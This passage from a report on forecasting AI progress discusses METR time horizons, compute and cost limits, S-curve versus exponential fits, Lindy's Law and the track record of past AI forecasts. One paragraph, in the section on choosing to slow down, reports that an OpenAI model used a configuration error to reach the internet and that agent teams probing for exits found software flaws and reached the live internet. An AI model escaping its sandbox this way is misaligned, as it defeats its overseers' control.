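Epoch's other answer is that models quickly become cheaper to use. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens (fragments of text) to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost still fell to about a third in eight months, a rate of roughly 5-fold a year. If a new ability requires 30 times as much reasoning as an old one, and costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year, then within about 18 months to two years it will cost no more than the old ability did.

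That helps people who can wait, but anyone who wants the strongest model on release day still pays for all the extra thinking. Epoch itself warns that small, cheap models may do better on benchmarks than in real use.

Bills may also be higher because models now take on bigger jobs. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, separates this from longer thinking about the same job. An agent that spends ten times as much on a task ten times as long has not become less efficient. In a related analysis, Redwood estimated that frontier models do tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would charge, and that this share has not risen as the tasks got longer.

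At 3%, a company could pay for several failed attempts and still save money, so the price of running a model does not yet limit its use on this kind of work. The supply of chips might limit it, though. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected a shortage that would raise the price of frontier models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. Most people could then see slower progress than METR's chart shows.

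### How far the inputs can take the trend

In 2024 many people took their view of these limits from a study by Epoch AI on whether scaling could continue to 2030. For each possible bottleneck, Epoch made a conservative estimate of supply and calculated the largest training run it would allow. It assumed that a run could last two to nine months and that a developer could get only 10–40% of the available power and chips for it. Epoch concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would be feasible by the end of the decade. It did not analyse in depth whether companies would choose to pay for such a run.

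Epoch replaced that study with a 2025 report for Google DeepMind. It projected training runs of about 10^29 FLOP by 2030 on clusters costing over $100 billion, and argued that revenue could justify the cost if it kept growing at its recent rate. Work in 2026 on chip shares and financing has since moved the debate to the question the first study left open.

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, Grok 4's in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A run of 10^29 FLOP would be 200 times larger. If training compute grows 5-fold a year from mid-2025, a developer would reach that size in late 2028. At 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which chip sales are growing, it would take until spring 2031. The case for continued growth in compute is strong for 2027 and fairly good for 2028, when leading companies can still take a larger share of the world's chips. Beyond that, growth depends on revenue that AI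 companies have not yet earned. A forecaster who extends the present trend to 2030 is therefore also forecasting one of the largest investment booms in history.

### Choosing to slow down

All these calculations estimate whether developers can keep going, and assume that they will want to. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It then used teams of AI agents to look for other ways out. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI relied on, and some reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI fixed the flaws and blocked internet access.

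Eleven days is about a tenth of a four-month doubling time, too little to see on a chart. At the same doubling time, a six-month halt across the industry would leave time horizons at about a third of their projected length. Some of the loss would be temporary, because chips would keep arriving during the halt and developers would restart with more compute. Limits on making or installing chips would have a more lasting effect.

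A single company has strong reasons not to stop for that long. In its prospectus, Anthropic agrees to have outside evaluators work inside the company, but according to Mowshowitz it will slow its development only if the whole industry does. It also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to speed up its own research. A long pause would therefore probably require an agreement between competitors or a government order.

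## Exponentials, S-curves and how long a trend lasts

The chips and data centres that companies have already ordered support a forecast to about 2028. Anyone who looks further ahead, or who distrusts explanations of what causes progress, has to decide how much they can infer about the future from the past curve alone.

Sceptics most often object that no exponential lasts. In an epidemic, the total number of cases grows almost exponentially while few people have been infected, then flattens towards a limit as fewer people are left to infect. This shape is called an S-curve, or sigmoid, and sceptics expect AI progress to follow one too.

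Both sides accept that growth must end eventually, but they disagree about how much this matters. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a sceptical newsletter post, treats accepting this limit as a large concession, because on an S-curve the yearly gains shrink and finally stop. It criticises Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, for mentioning the distinction on social media but leaving it out of his newsletter. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander replied in May 2026 that the objection is true of every process, so it doesn't help predict when a particular one will slow down.

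### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

The simplest S-curve is the logistic. METR uses this kind of curve to relate an AI's success rate to the length of a task, but here it relates the time horizon h to the date t:

h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate, and t₀ is the inflection point, the date when the curve is rising fastest and has reached half its ceiling. Long before t₀, the curve is almost identical to an exponential with a doubling time of 0.69/r. The curve's percentage growth rate is r × (1 − h/K), so it has fallen by only 1% from its initial value when the horizon h is 1% of the ceiling, and by half when the horizon is half the ceiling.

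The table shows three imaginary time horizons that all begin by doubling every four months.

| Time | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 1 year | 8 hours | 8 hours | 7.4 hours |
| 2 years | 64 hours | 64 hours | 39 hours |
| 3 years | 512 hours | 487 hours | 84 hours |
| 4 years | 4,096 hours | 2,906 hours | 98 hours |

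After a year, the lowest curve is only 7% below the exponential. Someone who knew the initial growth rate exactly and measured 7 hours at that point would calculate a ceiling of 56 hours. A measurement of 7.9 hours would give a ceiling of 632 hours, and 8 hours would give no ceiling. METR's measurements are far less precise than this. METR does not fit a logistic curve to its data, because until growth has visibly slowed, small differences in the data produce very different ceilings.

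Benchmark scores always flatten as they near 100%, whether or not ability is approaching a limit. A time horizon has no such maximum, so a lasting slowdown in its growth would be much better evidence of a real limit, provided the test still contained enough long tasks.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gives forecasts from several curves that fit METR's data about equally well. With an exponential curve, the 50% horizon reaches one month of human work in about September 2028. With a faster-than-exponential curve, it reaches one month in about November 2027. With a curve that has a ceiling, it almost never reaches one month.

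Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect the horizon to start growing faster eventually, because a model that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks has most of the skills it needs to do so over several months. The data alone can't rule out a plateau or an acceleration, so a forecaster's choice between them depends on other beliefs about AI.

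### The Wharton paper

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fitted a flattening curve at least as well as an exponential. They used METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their logistic curve had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. Its average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, which means typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

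The comparison depends heavily on measuring errors in minutes. Missing GPT-4's 5.4-minute horizon by 100% adds 29 to the total squared error, while missing GPT-5's 138-minute horizon by 10% adds 190. The 2025 models therefore largely determine the fit, and even large percentage errors on earlier models barely affect it. METR instead fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so equal percentage errors count equally. This is the more natural choice for testing exponential growth, which means growth by a constant percentage in each period. A logistic curve has a further problem, because its percentage growth can only fall, while METR's estimates show faster growth since 2024 than before.

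Ge and colleagues' curve implies a ceiling of roughly three to five hours, though they don't state one. It reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, which falls between o3, with a horizon of 94 minutes, and GPT-5, with a horizon of 138 minutes.

METR had already measured a model at about that level. In December 2025, seven weeks before the paper, it published an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which the paper's list of models omits. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* gives a confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty, so that result alone could not have settled the matter. On 20 February METR added Claude Opus 4.6, which it estimates at about 12 hours. METR had by then moved to its new suite, which gave recent models longer horizons, but applying the paper's reasoning to that suite still gives a ceiling of only four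 to seven hours. Alexander reprints a chart that adds the next model released after the analysis, and gives the paper first place in his "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame".

The paper also contains a more interesting model, which splits ability into the base model, improved by more data and larger size, and the reasoning that developers have trained for since o1. Each part follows its own S-curve, and reasoning multiplies the ability of the base model. In the model's fit to METR's data, the base curve passed its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning curve was due to pass its own in June 2026.

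The fit gives little reason to prefer these two S-curves to exponentials. Ge and colleagues also tried a version in which both parts grow exponentially, and its average squared error was 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's plain exponential. But METR's curve is a special case of that version, with the contribution of reasoning set to zero, so the two-part exponential could have done at least as well if Ge and colleagues had chosen its values to minimise this error. They fitted it to success rates on tasks instead, and they acknowledge that this makes the comparison between models unfair.

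Opus 4.6's result could not distinguish between the two-part model and METR's exponential, because their projections stayed close together until about July 2026, after which the two-part model flattens. METR's November update is therefore a better test. According to Newsroom America, METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. This counts against a plateau in mid-2026, though METR's average covers a long period and could hide a recent one.

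Ge and colleagues were more careful than their reputation suggests. They called continued exponential growth plausible and said they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of it were. The numbers above show that those forecasts were fragile, but Ge and colleagues' own forecast was just as fragile. The version of their paper for ICML, a machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, though, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

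### Solar panels, birth rates and aircraft

Other forecasters have also predicted a flattening too early. Alexander ranks official projections of solar power second. Year after year, the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* projected that new installations would level off, but they kept growing. The agency's main scenarios assumed that governments would adopt few new policies, so they were not pure forecasts, but many readers treated them as forecasts.

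Third place goes to the United Nations, which repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would soon stabilise in countries where they kept falling. A birth rate can't drop below zero, so the forecasters were certain to be right in the end. Alexander thinks the decline may have stopped in South Korea in 2025, but it continues in Colombia and Chile.

His example of a trend that stopped is aircraft speed. The official record rose from about 1,050 km/h in 1947 to about 3,530 km/h in 1976 and has not risen since. If it had kept growing at the same rate, it would now be about 28,000 km/h, roughly the speed of a satellite in low orbit. Engineers could have calculated the engines' limit in advance, but forecasting the end of the trend also required judging whether any government would pay for the next kind of engine, and none wanted to.

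Processor clock speeds had a similar history. They rose from about 5 megahertz in the first IBM personal computer in 1981 to nearly 4 gigahertz in 2004, then ran into problems with heat, and have not doubled since. But the number of transistors on a chip kept growing, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to add processor cores. In 2004, extending the trend in transistor counts would have produced a good forecast and extending the trend in clock speed a very bad one, although both measured progress in the same chips.

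These cases show that either mistake is possible. We can't tell from them which is more common, because Alexander chose his examples for being embarrassing and the aircraft record is famous because it stopped.

### One S-curve after another

The speed record rose for as long as it did because several technologies raised it in succession. Propeller aircraft approached their limit, then jets took over and approached theirs. A series of S-curves can look like a single exponential if each new one starts as the last one flattens. The blogger rob137 compares AI's new methods to petrol stations that appear out of the mist when the tank is running low. Drivers can't plan for them, but so far they have kept appearing.

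The growth rate of the time horizon depends heavily on when new methods arrive. Suppose that each new method multiplies the horizon by 100 and then yields no further gains. If a new method arrives every two years, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months on average. If the next one is a year late, the average doubling time over those three years is 5.4 months, and there is no progress for a year.

Epoch AI tested how well various curves predicted data left out of the fitting. On three of its four measures of capability, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, a steeper one for reasoning models and another for the rest. This supports Ge and colleagues' decision to treat reasoning as a separate technology, but not their claim that either part is flattening, because both lines are straight.

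As Ge and colleagues say, whether another method will arrive in time is a question for people who know the field. Extrapolators reply that these people can see the method that is running out but not its replacement, so they tend to overrate the obstacles. That is a fair reason to be wary of lists of obstacles. But reasoning is only one clear case of a replacement arriving on time, and one case can't establish how regularly replacements arrive.

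### A rule for complete ignorance

Alexander argues that people who don't understand the causes of a trend should by default expect it to last about as long as it already has, a rule he calls Lindy's Law. He asks the reader to imagine walking past a geyser with a sign that says it last erupted 100,000 years ago. An eruption in the next hour would be an extraordinary coincidence. If the sign says ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

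The rule follows from one assumption, that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the trend's life. Say the trend has lasted t years, and T is its total length, which nobody knows. The fraction already over, t/T, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend ends within s more years if T is less than t + s, which is the same as saying that t/T is greater than t/(t + s). The chance of that is

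1 − t/(t + s) = s/(t + s)

Alexander dates AI's "scaling era" from 2019, so by 2026 it had lasted seven years (t = 7). The chance of the trend ending within two more years is then 2/9, or the 22% he gives. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the same argument in 1993. As a student, he had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, eight years after East Germany built it, and worked out an even chance that it would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years; it fell 20 years after his visit.

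A forecaster has to decide when the trend began, and the answer depends heavily on that choice:

| Trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within 2 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar, since 1900 (Kurzweil) | 126 years | 2% | 4% |
| AI scaling, since 2019 (Alexander) | 7 years | 22% | 42% |
| Faster growth on Epoch's index, since April 2024 | 2.1 years | 49% | 70% |

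The bottom row best fits Alexander's wording. He says to measure a trend's age from its last change of shape, which on Epoch's index was around April 2024. METR's doubling time of three to four months also covers only the period since 2024. Someone who relies on the recent rate should therefore give it about an even chance of lasting another two years. But the rule covers any change of shape, including another acceleration, so the chance of a slowdown is smaller than these percentages.

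Alexander also says that the trend should last another seven years "on average". Seven years is the median, so the trend is as likely to end before then as after. The mean is infinite, because the chance of lasting at least s more years, t/(t + s), shrinks so slowly that very long durations dominate the average. A planner can use the median, but getting a finite mean requires an arbitrary limit on how long the trend could last, and the result depends on that limit. If the trend could last at most 70 more years, the mean would be 17 years. With a limit of 700 years it would be 32, and with 7,000 it would be 48.

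### Knowledge and selection

The assumption behind the rule is reasonable only for someone who knows almost nothing about the subject. The rule would give a 90-year-old an even chance of reaching 180. People would reject that estimate because they know roughly how humans age.

People know something about the causes of AI progress, though less than they know about ageing. The rule implies that the older a trend is, the less likely it is to end in a given year. A seven-year-old trend has a 12.5% chance of ending in the next year and, if it survives, an 11% chance in the year after. But AI progress has depended on compute growing several-fold each year, so continuing costs more every year, and the risk of the trend ending may rise too. For the near future, however, what is known about the causes suggests a lower risk. Infobae reports that METR, after its work at Anthropic in autumn 2026, saw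 no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. METR was not confident of this, and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment.

Selection is a subtler problem, because 2026 is not a random moment to ask about AI. People started arguing about the trend because it had become impressive, and a trend may be most impressive late in its life. If the public only notices a trend in the second half of its run, the chance of a seven-year-old trend ending within two years doubles to 44%, and the median time remaining falls from seven years to two years and four months. The bias could also run the other way if people start arguing about a new technology early, and nobody has measured which is more common.

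### Who has to explain what

Alexander uses Lindy's Law to put the burden of proof on anyone who says AI will never reach some alarming level. He asks those who claim to understand what drives progress to estimate data-centre growth and algorithmic improvement, and to explain why they reject the models other forecasters have already published. He asks the rest why they don't use Lindy's Law.

This is a good answer to someone who only repeats that exponentials end, though it does not justify confidence in the trend. By Alexander's own calculation, a trend dating from 2019 has a 42% chance of changing within five years, so someone who is sure of a forecast date in 2031 also needs a model. A sceptic who says only that the forecast is uncertain needs no further argument.

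### How wrong technology forecasts usually are

In 2013, Béla Nagy and colleagues tested trend forecasts against cost and production records for 62 technologies, which gives a better guide than a few famous successes and failures. For various past dates, they made forecasts using only the earlier data and compared them with what happened. They tested several rules, including a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which it falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles.

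*Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes a summary in which Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. The further ahead the forecast, the larger the error. The square root of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, rose linearly at about 2.5% a year, so the error itself grew at an increasing rate.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two laws again and found that their forecasts usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. The laws make almost the same prediction as long as production grows steadily. Similarly, extending AI progress by date and by total compute would give different results only once the growth of compute changed, so agreement between the two methods provides little independent support.

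Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large such errors should be and checked the result against 53 technologies. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by an average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks are permanent, so a good year does not make a bad one more likely. In the simplest version, where shocks in different years are unrelated, the variance of a forecast τ years ahead is

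σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the typical size of one year's shock and m is the number of years of data. The first term comes from shocks that have yet to happen. The second comes from getting the average rate wrong, an error that adds up every year, and it is large when the record is short.

Suppose that AI time horizons double three times a year on average, and that a typical year brings one doubling more or fewer than that. These would be the typical errors in either direction:

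| Years of past data | Forecast 2 years ahead | Forecast 5 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | factor of 3 | factor of 8 |
| 2 | factor of 4 | factor of 18 |

At three doublings a year, a factor of 18 in task length moves the date at which AI reaches a given length by only about 17 months. With seven years of data, the typical error in a five-year forecast is about one year. Extrapolators can therefore admit to large errors in task length and still be fairly sure of their dates.

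The method is weaker when a trend breaks. With seven years of data, a complete stop lasting five years, like the one in aircraft speeds, would produce an error about five times the typical size, which is practically impossible under the random walk. A return to METR's original seven-month doubling time would be a milder break, with an error a little over twice the typical size after five years. The 53 technologies may also include too few that stalled, because researchers tend to have long cost records for those that succeeded. A forecast for 2031 therefore needs both a range around the trend line and a separate estimate of the chance that the trend breaks.

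## Announced walls and the record of past forecasts

Advocates often cite the record of past AI forecasts, arguing that sceptics keep announcing that progress has stopped while models keep improving. In *A personal letter on transformative AI*, a former sceptic writes that over the past couple of years their more conservative predictions "consistently underestimated how much progress AI would make". Piper (2025), in *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress*, was struck by how badly people had predicted 2025 when they based their forecasts on whether they liked the technology. A fair count also has to include sceptics' correct forecasts and enthusiasts' mistaken ones.

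### The wall of autumn 2024

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that Google and Anthropic were also disappointed with their newest models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from larger pretraining runs had levelled off. In December he said the reason was that the data had stopped growing "because we have but one internet", a remark Dubach quotes in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*.

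By then many people had decided that scaling was dead. Willison (2024), in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, summarises an essay by Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleague Benedikt Ströbl on this change of mood. No company had produced a convincing leap since GPT-4, and developers were turning to inference scaling, which means letting a model compute for longer before it answers. The three thought it was too early to declare scaling dead, and they advised readers to discount the views of company insiders, who have a commercial interest in the question.

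The reports about pretraining were largely right. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and it scored far below the company's small reasoning model, o3-mini, on competition mathematics. On Epoch's index, models without reasoning training have improved less than half as fast as reasoning models.

Although the old method had slowed down, the best models were improving faster than before, and readers who concluded that AI progress was ending were proved wrong almost at once. On 20 December, the day after Willison's post, OpenAI announced o3, which scored 87.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI. According to Lee, o1, released that month, had a time horizon of about 40 minutes, ten times GPT-4's. METR later estimated o3's at about two hours.

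The essay also contained a more specific forecast, which has held up better. Narayanan and his co-authors expected inference scaling to help most with problems that have clear right answers, such as mathematics and code. They expected it to help little with translation into a language the model barely knows, because reasoning cannot supply idioms the model never learned. Two years later METR found models weaker at judgement than at coding, and Kapoor said he was not surprised, according to Newsroom America.

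### The disappointment with GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using it to talking to an expert with a doctorate. Users soon posted examples of the model making elementary mistakes. A fault in the software that chose between OpenAI's models made GPT-5 seem less capable on its first day. Many customers wanted the older GPT-4o back. Marcus called the new model overdue, overhyped and underwhelming, and The New Yorker ran the headline "What if A.I. doesn't get much better than this?"

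The complaints about the launch were fair, but the size of the step depends on the comparison. These figures use METR's January 2026 suite, with its later estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6:

| Models compared | Time between releases | Growth in 50% time horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 months | 61 times | 4.9 months |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 3.7 months | 1.8 times | 4.5 months |
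| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 months | 3.4 times | 3.4 months |

People remembered the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and expected another from GPT-5. GPT-5 was a similar jump from GPT-4, but OpenAI had already released most of the improvement in o1 and o3. People who had been using o3 since April therefore saw less than four months of progress when GPT-5 came out.

The step from o3 to GPT-5 looked smaller at the time than it does in the table. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at one and a half times o3's, which implies a doubling time of nearly seven months. METR (2026) raised the GPT-5 estimate by 55% when it changed its tasks in January. So in August 2025 a careful observer could have thought that progress had slowed to its long-run average, but not that it had stopped. GPT-5 also did not test whether larger pretraining runs still improved models, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used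 less compute to train it than to train GPT-4.5.

Pessimism about AI progress lasted into the autumn. In October Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the work of AI agents slop and put AGI about a decade away. By December he was comparing the effect of new coding agents on his profession to a magnitude 9 earthquake. Twyman, in *Daily AI Report from D.C*, recounts this from a podcast by Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, who admitted that he had become pessimistic just before the mood changed. But Karpathy's December remarks were about programming, and two months is too soon to judge a ten-year forecast. Wiblin's evidence also gives optimists reason for caution, because at its recent growth rate Anthropic's revenue would equal the output of the whole world in early 2028.

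GPT-6.2 Astra had a similarly mixed reception in late 2026. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, found it more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, and mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5. A model's reception is a poor guide to the pace of progress because it also depends on how the model behaves and how it is launched. Lewis argues that no existing scale measures capability itself, and that nobody can establish that AI is "hitting the wall" either. That standard is too strict for claims about a specific measure. For example, a prediction made in August 2025 that time horizons would stop growing would have been clearly wrong by the following February.

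### Whether AI needs a new design

LeCun and Marcus make a deeper objection, that language models will never reach general intelligence however far developers scale them. LeCun thinks the first general systems may still use deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Marcus expects a combination of deep learning with something else, such as explicit symbols and rules. Their predictions have had mixed results:

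| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| LeCun, January 2022: even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves the object on it | Wrong within about a year |
| Marcus, March 2022: deep learning is hitting a wall | Wrong about test scores, though models still state falsehoods with confidence, as he said they would |
| Marcus, January 2025: no AGI in 2025 | Right |
| Both: language models alone will not reach AGI | Nobody can test this yet |

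The last prediction is hard to test because developers keep adding to language models, for instance by letting them run programs to check their work. In 2025 Marcus argued that o3 and Grok 4 had vindicated him, since they combine a neural network with an ordinary code interpreter. If he is right, part of the new design has already arrived without interrupting the measured trends.

In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus also argues that Altman has come to agree with him. Altman had written that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Fourteen months later, he bet that researchers would find another architecture that improved on the transformer as much as the transformer had improved on its predecessor. But someone can expect a better architecture without thinking that AGI requires one.

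In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument the objection that AGI needs a new paradigm, and asks how long one would take to arrive. The transformer was nine years old, so Lindy's Law gives a median wait of nine years for an advance of the same size, and a 25% chance of one within three years. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance of one within about five. Even someone who thinks AGI needs a new paradigm should therefore take the possibility of AGI around 2030 seriously.

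The same rule gives a 25% chance that a successor to the transformer is more than 27 years away, and a 25% chance that a successor to deep learning is more than 48 years away. The rule also counts any advance of the right size, but AGI might need a particular one, or two in a row. Alexander thinks the real wait will be shorter than the rule implies because the number of AI researchers has grown quickly.

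Alexander also has an argument that doesn't depend on Lindy's Law. Companies have little reason to bet on a new design while more compute still improves language models. If that stops, they will try existing proposals in data centres they have already built. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up. He concludes that a new paradigm would probably start about where language models stopped.

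This conclusion is doubtful. Developers added reasoning to existing language models, so the models kept what they had already learned. A design as different as LeCun's world models might have to learn much of it again. Neural networks lagged behind rival methods for decades before overtaking them in image recognition in 2012. If LeCun and Marcus are right about the design, it becomes much harder to predict when AGI will arrive, though it could still come early.

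### Forecasts with numbers attached

In 2022, before ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions, made predictions about AI. The institute later published the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened by mid-2025:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
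| Best score on MATH (competition problems) | 21% | 9% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 44% | 20% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 9% | 2% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters expected even less than the experts. The rapid rise of language models explains the misses in all four rows, so they should not be counted as separate failures. The institute has since set up a standing panel of experts, which gave a 23% chance of very rapid progress by 2030, but it is too early to score that forecast.

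On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours and her 80th percentile was 40 hours. Five weeks later, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In November, it found that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026). That is roughly 40 hours, or about Cotra's 80th percentile.

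Her choice of growth rate explains much of the miss. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she says she started from the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours by December, and added some time in case progress had sped up. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, the horizon would have grown from 4.8 hours to 13 between the releases of Opus 4.5 and Astra. At the 109-day doubling time that METR then measured for the period since 2024, it would have reached 29 hours. The reported 40 hours is above both, though METR changed its tasks in the meantime.

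In March Cotra revised her guess to more than 100 hours by the end of the year. If Astra's 40 hours in September doubled every 3.6 months, the frontier would be at about 85 hours by then, so her revised guess may turn out slightly too high. In January she extended the recent trend in Epoch's index to forecast a score of 169 by the end of the year. That looks close to exact, since Astra scored 167 in September.

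People have tended to underestimate AI benchmark scores, but Cotra's predictions for 2025 were too high on almost every benchmark. But she expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $17 billion, and it reached about $30 billion.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised her in 2026. She had thought that AI would probably still be unable, by the end of the year, to write a paper from scratch that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue would accept. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis was announced in November. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof may not strictly meet her condition, because a human mathematician shares the credit, but it is far harder than what she had in mind.

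Other forecasts made in 2026 were also too low. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures the length of task a model can do when it must answer without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They now think Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, while METR's estimate for Anthropic was close to 2.

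*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, made the opposite mistake. It had an intelligence explosion passing human level in mid-2027. When its forecasters graded it in February 2026, they found that progress had run at about two-thirds of the expected pace, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). At that pace, an event expected 26 months after publication would take 39 months and arrive in mid-2028. But the forecasters moved their forecast for AGI to between 2029 and 2032, so slow progress explains only part of the delay.

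Kokotajlo said in January that the team's estimates were already later than 2027 when they published the scenario, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which relays The Guardian. The team had also built a new forecasting model. According to the Japanese technology editor 一色 in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, it took more account of shortages of power, data centres and chips, and gave central dates of May 2031 for AI that programs almost autonomously and July 2034 for superintelligence.

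Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November 2026 the team moved its forecast for AI that outperforms human AI researchers back to 2027. It did so because METR's findings at Anthropic implied a speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but it is hard to plan around a date that moves by several years within twelve months.

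Naam compares the scenario with real work instead. At an 80% success rate, the scenario implied task lengths 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's. Slow outside testers and impossible tasks could explain much of that difference, but the scenario's task lengths would still be too long by a factor of roughly two to eight.

On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, the median date for the first general AI system moved from around 2031 to around 2033 during 2025, while benchmark scores kept rising. Better results in text and code are not enough to meet the question's criteria, which also require a system that can assemble a complicated model car. Dates also move later just because time passes. Someone who gives AGI an 11% chance of arriving in each remaining year always has a median about six years away, so every year without AGI makes the date a year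 later. That could account for half of the shift on Metaculus.

### Which forecasts people remember

Alexander, who helped to publicise *AI 2027*, recommended it because of Kokotajlo's record. In a 2021 blog post, Kokotajlo had described how AI would develop up to 2026. "He got it all right," Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, before listing some misses, including a wave of AI propaganda that never came. The forecast was impressive for someone writing before ChatGPT, but people noticed it because it had come true. If 100 people had written such posts and each had a 5% chance of being mostly right by luck, the chance of at least one success would be over 99%. Predictions made after a forecaster becomes known are a fairer test, and *AI 2027* has done less well so far.

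Sceptics' failed forecasts also get more attention than their correct ones. Alexander collects embarrassing forecasts of a plateau, but few people collect the names of those who correctly doubted Elon Musk in 2024, when he predicted AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Sceptics have favourite stories too. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, retells one from the 1960s, when people expected airliners to keep getting faster and Boeing treated the 747 as a sideline to its supersonic airliner, which it never finished.

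Enthusiasts have been making mistaken forecasts about AGI for far longer than sceptics have about language models. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. According to Observer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at Davos in January 2026 that AI might handle most software engineering from start to finish within six to twelve months. In October, OpenAI's agents still needed help with three-quarters of the tasks that involved writing code to run models for users.

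Yet a list of failed AGI dates is weak evidence about the next one. Until AGI exists, the only forecasts that can have failed are those that said it would have arrived by now, whether it is one year away or a hundred. Forecasts of test scores are more informative because they can be too high or too low every year.

Forecasts registered in advance avoid most of the selection problem. Since 2022, such forecasts of AI test results have been too low more often than too high, with Cotra's for 2025 the main exception. This record is a good reason to doubt claims that models will remain unable to do some well-defined, checkable task for years. It is much weaker evidence for any predicted AGI date, because AGI depends on abilities that these tests barely cover.

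Some of the warnings from November 2026 will soon reach their deadlines. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. If neither happens by May 2027, that would not prove him wrong, because he did not call either one likely, but sceptics will probably add his warning to their list of failed forecasts.

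## AI that speeds up AI research

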